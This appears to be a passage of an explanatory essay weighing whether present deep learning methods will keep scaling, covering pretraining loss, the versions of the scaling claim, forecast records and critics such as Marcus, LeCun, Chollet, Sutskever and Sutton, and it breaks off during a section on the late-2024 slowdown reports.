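# Will present deep learning methods keep scaling? The arguments, the evidence, and technology readiness levels as a measure of AI maturity

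## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. The leading companies have improved their systems in large part by spending more to train bigger networks on more text with more chips. Some researchers think today's networks and training methods will reach far greater capability if companies keep adding computing power, data and money. Others expect those methods to stop improving before then, and think getting there will require new ones.

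Forecasts of AI depend heavily on whether present methods suffice. If they do, progress follows spending, and forecasters can use measurable quantities such as chip orders and power contracts. If they don't, progress depends on discoveries, which are hard to date. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that most leading language models now use. Nobody in 2015 could have predicted the year. A forecaster who thinks AI needs another idea as important can be quite sure it will come and still have no basis for choosing between two years and twenty.

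### How a model learns to predict a word

A neural network is a very large formula. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies some simple functions and passes the output to the next layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights. A network's architecture is the layout of these computations, including how many layers there are and what connects to what. The transformer is an architecture whose distinctive part is attention, a step in which the network calculates, for each word in a text, how much every earlier word should count.

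*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", a language model produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the model's weights are random, so "chocolate" is about as likely as "carburettor". Pretraining improves the predictions by repeating a procedure described in *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026). The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, a formula measures the error in its predictions, and the training program traces that error back through the network and adjusts the weights to make the true text more likely. Taking many small steps of this kind, each in the direction that reduces the error, is called gradient descent.

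The error for a single word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If "chocolate" got 5%, the error is about 3.0; if further training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to about 0.69. The average error over text the model has not seen is the pretraining loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Logarithms to base 2 give the error in bits, which is the storage that a file compressor would need for the word if it used the model's predictions. "Chocolate" takes 4.3 bits at 5% and one bit at 50%.

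So predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) goes further, arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* explains in stages how learning to predict text could produce something like intelligence. A model first learns how common each letter is, which cuts its prediction error, or loss, from 8 bits per character to around 5. Learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. The model then learns which words tend to appear together, and at roughly 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. Humans manage about 0.7. The remaining gap consists of things that are rare and hard to learn. For example, a model that picks "he" or "she"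 at random for a person called Janelle does worse than a perfect one by less than 0.02 bits per character on average, though any reader would notice the mistake at once. On this view, a tiny fall in loss late in training can reflect a large gain in understanding. Branwen had long found the argument too much like a magic trick and accepted it only when GPT-3 worked.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text but is not yet a useful assistant. Companies therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), which does not affect the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Suppose the prompt is "How many $3 chocolate bars can a person buy with $20?" The model writes many attempts, a program checks whether each one ends in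 6, and training makes the model more likely to use the kind of working that led to the correct answer.

Each token a model writes takes another pass through the network, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the "6" take very roughly 2,000 times the computation of a one-token reply. The computation used to run a trained model is called inference compute, and a company can use more of it on a hard question without retraining the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model, counted in FLOP.

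### Three versions of the claim

Much of the argument over whether "present methods will keep scaling" comes from people meaning different things by it. The strict version is that the same architecture and training recipe, only larger, will reach much greater capability. The middle version allows incremental improvements within the same family of methods. The broad version is only that neural networks trained by gradient descent will reach that capability, whatever training stages people add.

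Here is where some concrete changes fall.

| Change | What it involves | Narrowest version that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | More weights and more data, with the same layout and recipe | Strict |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Many sub-networks in one layer, with each token passing through only a few of them | Middle |
| A new optimiser | A different rule for turning the measured error into changes to the weights | Middle |
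| RL for reasoning | An extra training stage that rewards correct final answers | Broad |
| A network that keeps learning after release | Weights that go on changing during use, where a standard released model keeps them fixed | Broad if the learning uses gradient descent, otherwise none |

The RL row depends on the date. In 2020, a training stage that rewarded long reasoning would have been an addition to the recipe behind GPT-3. By December 2026 it is part of the recipe, so even the strict version of the claim permits as much of it as anyone can pay for. The claim gets easier to defend each time a company adopts an invention. Someone who said in 2023 that pretraining would not be enough can fairly complain about this, although a defender of scaling can answer that nobody had to discard the old network.

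Architecture has borderline cases too. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology outlet The Information reported that it was a looped transformer. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) describes this as a model that runs information through the same block several times. A week after the release, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still called the claims about the architecture rumours. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, quotes Pachocki as saying that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. If The Information's report is right, Astra counts as a change of architecture under the strict version. Under the middle version it looks like routine tinkering, and the idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

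Branwen's essay has its own names for two of the positions. The "strong scaling hypothesis", which is close to the strict version, is that once somebody has found an architecture that scales, simply training ever larger networks produces more sophisticated behaviour. The "weak scaling hypothesis", which the essay attributes to DeepMind as of 2020, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, although each piece will scale once they have it. Someone who holds the weak hypothesis rejects the strict version and probably the middle one, but can still agree with supporters of the strong hypothesis on the broad version, because the missing pieces might all be neural networks trained by gradient descent.

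The three versions also differ in how useful they are to a forecaster. The strict version, if true, supports the full forecast from spending described above. The middle version supports most of it, provided the small improvements keep arriving at a steady rate. The broad version is the easiest to believe and the hardest to refute, but it is much less useful for forecasting. "Whatever training stages people add" could include a stage that nobody has thought of yet, so progress might have to wait for a discovery.

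### What would count as much greater capability

The least demanding reading of the claim that deep learning will keep scaling is that benchmark scores will keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which models score higher for doing well on harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses a single statistical model to place the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests on the same scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models' scores are meaningful only in comparison with those.

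A more demanding reading is that AI could do most paid mental work. The usual measure of this is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, most often 50%. It measures difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

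A long horizon does not show that AI can do people's jobs, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. And a program can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and outcomes that no program can grade. METR (2026) also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that relies on vision, and warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. A model could improve rapidly on both measures and still be unable to do a good deal of paid work.

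The third reading is that AI could automate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of each operation. Three times the compute with a twofold multiplier acts like six times the compute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own research work is the plausible cause. METR investigators found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. They think AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted, though the public version of their report omits the evidence for that. Cotra,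 who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company says it "may imminently meet" it.

Automated research complicates the choice between spending and discovery, because if AI systems can find new methods, money spent on running them can produce discoveries as well as bigger models. A person could believe that present methods will never be enough on their own and still expect adequate ones soon. How soon depends on whether AI systems can find a new kind of method or only refine existing ones, and overall progress could double in either case.

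### Why agreement on the facts does not settle it

Two people can agree on the target and every measurement and still disagree about whether present methods keep scaling. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025) had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL. The scores appear to be values on Epoch's index; if so, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models.

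One reader will take this as evidence that better prediction had stalled and that further progress took a new idea. Another will point out that the new models were still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and that OpenAI had found a second way to use computing power. Both have their facts right, but the first is denying the strict version of the claim as it stood in 2023, while the second is affirming the broad version.

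Newer data leave the same room for disagreement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted the loss against the date, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute. The published curve alone can't separate the gains from bigger training runs from the gains from better methods, and the strict and middle versions disagree mostly about that split. To disagree usefully, the two readers would have to name a recipe, an amount of compute and a task, and then bet on the result.

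### Readiness as a separate measure

Technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from NASA, rate a technology's maturity by what people have already shown to work, and in what setting. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles; at level 9, the complete system has worked in real operation. The levels therefore describe systems that exist, while the argument about scaling concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Each rating also applies to a particular use. The model behind a phone keyboard can be at level 9 for suggesting the next word, but would rate far lower for running a factory.

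## The case that present methods are enough

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" for AI that would reproduce human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) Christiano put the chance of this at over 10%, which was high enough that he wanted safety researchers to prepare for it. A decade later, the leading laboratories are spending most of their money on something close to prosaic AGI.

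The argument that it will work has five premises:

1. General methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that people designed around their own knowledge of a problem.
2. Neural networks have improved predictably as companies made them bigger.
3. A model can predict varied data well only by learning about whatever produced the data.
4. No barrier has stopped the trend so far.
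5. The inputs can still grow.

Premise 3 is based on reasoning about what a task requires. The other premises extrapolate from past patterns, although the one about inputs also relies on engineering estimates.

### General methods against hand-built knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the classic case for premise 1. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same sequence in field after field. Researchers build what they know into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from rivals who put more computation into search or learning. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing power can get ahead only by adding knowledge, but far more computing power becomes available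 in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

A chess program built on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, when most researchers were working on programs that used human understanding of the game. They objected that people didn't play this way. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation, beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

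The speech example also shows a limit of the argument. Hidden Markov models won by using more computation, and deep learning then displaced them by using more still. Sutton's history therefore supports whichever general method makes the best use of computation at the time, but it does not show that transformers trained on text will be the last such method. It supports the broad version reasonably well but offers very little support for the strict one. Sutton also wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained mostly on human writing does not fit that description well.

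Researchers at Google DeepMind, including co-founder Shane Legg, state the argument more abstractly. Learning is a search through possible models and planning is a search through possible futures, so if search is central to intelligence, more computation should mean more intelligence. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that brute-force search fails in chess and nearly every other domain that isn't a toy problem. The gains come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out. Computation helps a great deal once someone has a method like that, which is roughly the middle version of the argument.

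### From predictable loss to understanding

The best evidence for the strict version is probably GPT-3. Branwen had expected the gains from size to tail off at around 100 billion weights, because results from several other large models seemed to suggest it. GPT-3 was well past that point, with 117 times as many weights as its predecessor, and Branwen saw no departure from the trend. GPT-3's design dated from early 2018, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as obsolete, so its size was most of what was new. The fitted formula implied that another thousandfold increase in training compute would cut the loss by 28%, from 1.73 to 1.24.

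GPT-4 gave similar support. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imagined debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained in the same way with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

Nobody could predict what a model with a given loss would be able to do. Branwen asked what abilities a loss of 1.24 would bring, answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody who did. Defenders of scaling need premise 3 to infer ability from loss.

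The earlier account of a model learning letters, then words, then meaning explains why late gains might be valuable. Branwen also argues that a network will eventually learn general procedures instead of memorising examples. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for addition, so memorising works better early in training. But the internet contains far more sums than any network could store, and past some point the simplest way to predict them all is to do the addition. On this view, small models look shallow because their training ended while memorising still worked better.

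Patel's Believer also points out that training a language model on computer code makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language, perhaps because it learns a structure that the two share. The Believer also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board, and could then reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal activations.

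The Skeptic replies that intelligence is the ability to compress, which is different from having the results of someone else's compression. Plato was not less intelligent than a modern reader just because the reader knows some biology. If gradient descent did the compressing, the finished model may have the knowledge without the ability to produce more of it. The Othello result doesn't settle this, because training also produced the model's map of the board.

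Branwen's own doubt is more practical. Perfect prediction would take understanding, but real training might never get close to perfect prediction. Getting close might take more text than exists, or the model might keep learning facts without developing any deeper understanding. The premise is therefore only that ability will follow if the loss gets low enough. It applies to any predictor, whatever its architecture, so it supports all three versions of the claim equally.

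### Barriers and inputs

For premise 4, Patel's Believer asks why a ceiling on deep learning should lie between mediocre and advanced reasoning. We might have expected a fundamental limit to stop models before they developed common sense. The Skeptic thought a limit was near because Google's Gemini Ultra used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored about the same, and because nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. Within a year OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which made the objection about reinforcement learning much harder to defend.

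Patel settled on a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% probability that the Skeptic was right about language models and everything like them. Since the 70% includes better algorithms, it applies to the middle version of the claim.

Premise 5 has the same feature. Patel's Believer estimates that the world could afford to scale up GPT-4 by another factor of 10,000 before the cost reached 1% of world output. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Without the factor for algorithms, which the strict version excludes, the yearly increase is 3.75-fold. A separate question is whether data, chips, power and money will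 allow even that rate for much longer.

### What laboratory leaders say

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was saying AGI was three to five years away, down from ten years the previous autumn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that if scaling laws hold for another year or two, they will probably bring what he calls "powerful AI", according to the Taiwanese news report *AI指數級成長？* (林, 2026).

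These people are raising money for the thing they are forecasting, so how they spend it may be more informative than their forecasts. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if growth came a year later than he expected, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". He seems to have real doubts about the timing but few about the method.

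The DeepMind group is more reserved about the method too. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe, including its reinforcement learning and long reasoning, is insufficient for human-level AGI. Their list of missing pieces includes much longer memory, learning that continues after release, and reliable decisions in interactive settings. But they class these as "evolutions" of present methods, because many researchers are already working on them with frontier-scale models. They keep "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Under that classification, someone can think the current recipe falls short and still expect to reach AGI without a paradigm shift. A sceptic could fairly object that continual learning is a large change to call an evolution when nobody has made it work yet.

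### How the forecasts have fared

If the case for scaling were mostly hype, people persuaded by it should have expected too much. The writer Benjamin Todd tested this by scoring 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
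| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
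| AI solves an open maths problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low, although a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

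Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, Todd treated scores as if they rose in a straight line. They were following a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size step as a rise from 10% to 20%, whereas Todd had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

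Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had already surprised most experts.

Other forecasts have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026.

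AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four were wrong, all because they expected change too early. Five forecasts picked by an anonymous website are thin evidence, but they show that forecasters' track record depends heavily on which forecasts one counts. Three of the four wrong predictions were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and join the workforce as agents that same year. Todd's clearest examples of forecasters underestimating AI come from tests and mathematics. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now.

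The track record is good evidence against the prediction that benchmark progress would fade in 2025 or 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon do most paid work.

### A trend that nobody can explain

Nobody has a settled theory of why loss falls so smoothly with scale, or of why particular abilities appear when they do, so the trend could stop without warning. In 2022 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued that deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns. According to 林, he cited research on GPT-3 in which truthfulness, reasoning and common sense became problems as the models grew. His forecast did badly, but supporters of scaling may still have no way of knowing when the trend will end.

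Patel's Believer answers that invention usually comes before theory. Engineers built steam engines for a century before physicists fully understood thermodynamics. Chip makers found a way to extend Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, each time it seemed about to end, even though it was never a law of physics.

The steam engine shows that a technology can improve without a theory, but not how far it can improve. Moore's law lasted because engineers kept changing how they made chips, so the analogy supports the middle version more than the strict one. Branwen also wrote in 2020 of its general slowdown. Patel's Believer cites eight orders of magnitude of steady improvement, a factor of 100 million. That record is a good reason to expect the next factor of ten to help, but a much weaker reason to expect another factor of 100 million to go equally well,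 which is what the Believer wants to conclude.

### The methods changed along the way

The other objection is that companies have kept adding new methods since GPT-3. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 the later training stages had begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. Todd's main prediction in March 2025 was that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. The prediction has held up so far, but of those four, GPT-3 relied only on pretraining.

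Branwen predicted some of this. The 2020 essay described a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on text, video and robotics data, at the centre of a reinforcement learning agent that practised thousands of tasks. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." The guess was impressive and already included training stages that GPT-3 did not have.

Anthropic also attributes the gains in intelligence it could identify to human research, according to 林, who quotes the system card for its Claude Mythos model (the technical report that accompanies a release). Anthropic's point was that AI had not yet done that research. But the need for the research counts against the strict version of the claim, which implies that none should have been necessary.

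A defender of scaling can reply that the additions were fairly simple and that companies found them quickly. That is true, and it supports the broad version. But the broad version generalises from far fewer cases than the graphs suggest. Although the curves may cover eight orders of magnitude, a new training stage has arrived in time to keep progress going only a handful of times. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress came from new methods and how much from computation.

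## The case that something new is needed

Most of the best-known critics of scaling don't object to neural networks. Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever did some of the work that made deep learning succeed, and Sutton wrote the essay that supporters of scaling like to quote. They think present systems lack some ability that more text and chips won't supply. They disagree about which ability it is, and some think the others' remedies are a mistake.

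### Gary Marcus: rules that hold every time

A spreadsheet that multiplies two columns is as reliable on the millionth row as on the first, because it applies the same rule to whatever numbers the cells hold. Marcus thinks neural networks never fully learn such rules. They learn from examples, so they do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. On this view, a larger model trained on more examples will fail less often, but for the same reason.

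Branwen argued that a network that sees enough sums will eventually learn to add. Marcus answered in 2022 that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeats the point and offers Grok 3 as evidence. Elon Musk said the model had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, yet it confidently told Marcus about a Montana earthquake that never happened, and it could not label the parts of a bicycle. These anecdotes show that the extra compute did not eliminate such errors, but they don't show how fast the errors were becoming rarer, which a forecaster would want to know.

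Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logical relations between concepts. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives an example from Cyc, a symbolic AI project that began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements. Given "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", Cyc's software can infer that seeing your child would make you smile.

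Hybrids can also learn from much less data. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built one that answers questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a robot test in which a hybrid solved a three-block puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. Both tasks involve small, orderly settings, though, where the relevant concepts are fairly easy to specify in advance.

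The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses symbolic methods herself, thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into maths was "almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules have so many exceptions. Sutton told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake". LeCun has called the hybrid approach "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

In a May post, Marcus (2026) called it "absolute vindication" that the laboratories now use symbolic tools and harnesses (the software around a model that lets it run programs and open files). But language models learn to write and run Python programs through ordinary gradient descent, so a supporter of the broad version can claim the same success.

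By November Marcus was writing mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He accepts that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it is improving fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. Judging from Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he still thinks pure language models won't reach AGI.

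### Yann LeCun: predicting what an action will do

LeCun publicly mocked Marcus's claim in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but he does not think language models will reach human-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry has invested hundreds of billions on the assumption that they will, and that this is "complete BS".

LeCun calls the missing ability a world model. A robot about to push a glass across a table should be able to predict that the glass will slide, or fall if it is near the edge. With a good enough world model, the robot could plan by simulating many actions and picking the one with the best result.

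LeCun argues that a bigger language model wouldn't learn what everybody knows about glasses and tables, because people rarely write it down. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. Adding video alone to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list every possible next frame and give each a probability, as a language model does with words. A model that predicts each pixel also wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as how the leaves on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts a compact summary of the next scene that leaves out such details.

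AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, goes somewhat further. Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that an agent can't learn to act by watching video, because it needs to try things to find out what causes what.

Supporters of scaling can cite the Othello experiment, in which a network trained only on lists of moves built an internal map of the board. This is a good answer to the claim that text can never produce a world model. But the moves determine the position of every piece, whereas a written account of a falling glass leaves out nearly everything about the fall.

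LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which according to Smith (2025) aims to build systems that understand physics and have persistent memory. It has raised over $1 billion, so he too has a financial stake in his forecast. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a summit that year he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. He thinks this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

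The argument is strongest for physical work. A system that could never clear a table might still automate AI research, and LeCun's examples give little reason to doubt that. His proposed replacement is also a neural network trained by gradient descent, so he accepts the broad version of the claim.

### François Chollet and Ilya Sutskever: coping with the unfamiliar

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, defined intelligence in a 2019 paper as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Under this definition, high skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can always increase it with more training data. Scaling might therefore raise nearly every test score without making a system more intelligent.

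His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, tries to measure the difference. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People can do most of the original puzzles without practice. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. Chollet argued that the models did badly because they retrieve and recombine patterns from training, while a new puzzle requires a new procedure. He wanted to use neural networks to guide a search through short programs for one that fits the examples.

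OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then did far better in December 2024, and Chollet called it a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks. He also suggested that o3's reasoning steps were in effect programs written in ordinary language, and that the model was searching through them. He changed his mind about what the leading models could do but kept his theory. This resembles Marcus's claim of vindication, except that Chollet had committed to a test beforehand.

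Symbolic search still shows some promise. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network and solves 13% of the public puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural entry, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related complaint to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Models do very well on tests but make silly mistakes in real work, and he thinks this is because they generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect this student to have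 the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student. More training makes more problems familiar to a model, but it may not make the model better at learning from a few examples.

Sutskever expects scaling to keep bringing improvements while something important stays missing, and he said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He rejects the strict version and probably accepts the broad one, since nothing suggests that he has given up on neural networks, but he declined to describe his alternative in any detail. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks Sutskever declared the new age a little early, and that it is beginning now because coding agents have made it much easier to try out ideas.

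### Rich Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel: learning after release

Sutton thinks that freezing a model's weights at release rules out most of what matters about intelligence. He argues that an animal learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, whereas a language model is trained on what people have said, with no goal in the world and no feedback that would reveal its errors.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. If this is right, no training run, however large, can teach an agent everything it needs to know. Training in a simulator has the same limit, and the two founders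 call synthetic data "a big mistake".

The usual obstacle to such learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new material loses what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that uses gradient descent but keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning. His remedy therefore fits the broad version, even though he thinks language models account for only about a quarter of intelligence.

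The hypothesis may support a weaker conclusion than he wants. People also work with incomplete knowledge of the world, and a fixed model can look things up and keep notes, and developers can replace it every few months. Patel asks whether that is good enough for most jobs.

Patel (2025) argues that big companies have been slow to use AI because it is hard to get it to do ordinary human work, not because managers are stubborn. A new employee is often not much use for the first few months, and becomes valuable by absorbing context and correcting small mistakes. A language model can pick up a user's preferences during a long session, but forgets them when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Even a very good student would not learn much from the notes.

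Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that the laboratories were paying a chain of suppliers to build environments in which AI models learned to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that laboratories close to a system that learns as people do would not need to train each skill in advance. A laboratory could reply that teaching Excel once is more efficient than having a million copies of a model learn it separately, so the spending is only weak evidence that its researchers think such a system is far off.

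Patel is the critic whose forecast has changed most. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, because AI systems may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then make a great deal of progress in a single year. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He seems to have concluded that automated researchers will find whatever is missing. Lambert doubts this, and expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of research without making models "dramatically different in nature".

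### The slowdown reports of late 2024

For a few months the critics appeared to be right. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. OpenAI employees and other researchers partly blamed a shortage of good text. Reuters found delays and disappointing results at other laboratories, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off.

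Marcus took the reports to confirm what he had been saying since 2022. The investor Marc Andreessen said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws were only empirical observations and that some scepticism was healthy. Altman wrote that there was no wall.

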